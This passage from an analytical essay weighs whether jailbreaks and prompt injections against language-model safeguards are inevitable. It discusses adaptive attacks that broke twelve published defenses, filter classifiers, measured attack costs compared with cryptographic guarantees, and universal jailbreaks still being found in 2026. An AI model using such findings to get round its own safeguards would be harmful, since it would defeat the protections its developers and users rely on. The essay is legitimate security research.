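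The study is strong evidence that skilled people with enough resources can find inputs that defeat defenses, but it doesn't show what finding them costs. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and said they weren't trying to measure how hard each defense was to break. When they attacked the filters, their search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a developer would normally hide from users.

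Of the twelve defenses, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others were meant to stop prompt injections. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers, much less capable than the large ones that now protect the leading commercial models, so the study can't show how much those larger classifiers cost to break. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, which fits the case for measuring cost.

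The 42 results aren't a random sample either. Researchers choose which defenses to attack, and a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. Many of the defenses that broke had also been inadequately tested by their inventors. A developer that tests its safeguards with adaptive attacks before release has some reason to expect a better result, though it would be unwise to assume nobody will ever break them.

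### Observed costs and cryptographic guarantees

A pessimist can accept that cost matters and still deny that anyone knows what a jailbreak costs. The measured cost depends on how long particular people searched with the methods they knew, so it no longer applies if someone finds a better method. A cipher's work factor has a firmer basis because it depends on a precisely stated mathematical problem that experts have tried to solve for decades.

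Nasr and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They say some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computing than current technology can provide, and argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure in this sense if a cluster of processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

Cipher users can also stay ahead of attackers by lengthening the key. Each added bit doubles the work of guessing the key and hardly slows the user down. If attackers get a thousand times as much computing, ten more bits make up for it. No similar method is known for classifiers. A developer can make a classifier stricter, but then it refuses more harmless requests.

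The reply is that most security already depends on observed costs. A bank trusts its safe to resist burglars for 15 minutes because testers have tried to open it, not because anyone has proved it. Companies use ordinary software even though nearly all of it has undiscovered flaws, because flaws take effort to find and companies can repair the ones that turn up. If a safeguard were worthless without a proof, most locks and computer systems would be worthless too.

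Cryptography also relies on unproven assumptions. The time-lock puzzles in Ball and colleagues' main proof would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Newer puzzles rest on a different assumption, which researchers hope will survive quantum attacks. People trust these assumptions because many experts have tried and failed to break them. Part of the difference between a cipher and a classifier is how much of this evidence each has.

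The reply shows that an observed cost can be a sound basis for security, but not that the cost of a jailbreak is as stable as the cost of opening a safe. A new jailbreaking method can spread in a day and work on every copy of a model. If there is a 20% chance each quarter that somebody publishes a cheap way to break a particular safeguard, the safeguard's measured cost has only a 41% chance of staying valid for a year.

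Developers can often repair a hosted model within days, but only if they notice the new attack method and find a repair that also works on its variants. A measured cost therefore answers the inevitability argument for a stated attacker and a limited period, but it can't support a claim that a safeguard will work permanently.

### What the pessimists got right

The pessimists were right to warn about bad testing. Schwinn and colleagues predicted in 2023 that research on language models would repeat the faulty evaluations in earlier work on images, and the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke are clear evidence that it did.

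Those who made the inevitability arguments were also right to expect better automated attacks. In 2023, Carlini and co-authors found that existing attacks on text struggled to break models trained to refuse, and they conjectured that an improved attack might succeed. Zou and co-authors published such an attack the same year, and it also worked on commercial models whose weights they didn't have.

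Researchers have also kept finding inputs that defeat safeguards, as the inevitability arguments implied they would. The UK AI Security Institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, including in pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that withstood FAR.AI's search.

The pessimists were less accurate about progress. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues warned that the field risked "treading water", working hard without meaningful improvement. That describes many of the defenses in research papers, but not the strongest commercial safeguards. Layered classifiers stop far more attacks than refusal training alone, though there is too little published data on how long experts take to break systems to show how much harder it has become. Schwinn and colleagues promised to reassess their arguments after a year or more.

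Filters have also done better with language models than their failure with images would suggest. In a 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues cited early results indicating that filtering might work for language models, and later experience partly supports this. Adaptive attacks beat the small filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but larger classifiers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, though they haven't eliminated them.

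The theorems made no predictions about how many hours or dollars an attack would take, so increases in either don't refute them. Such increases do refute the further claim that work on safeguards can't make any practical difference because some attack always exists. Even so, the longest exact search time the institute has published is only a little over seven hours, about one working day for an expert.
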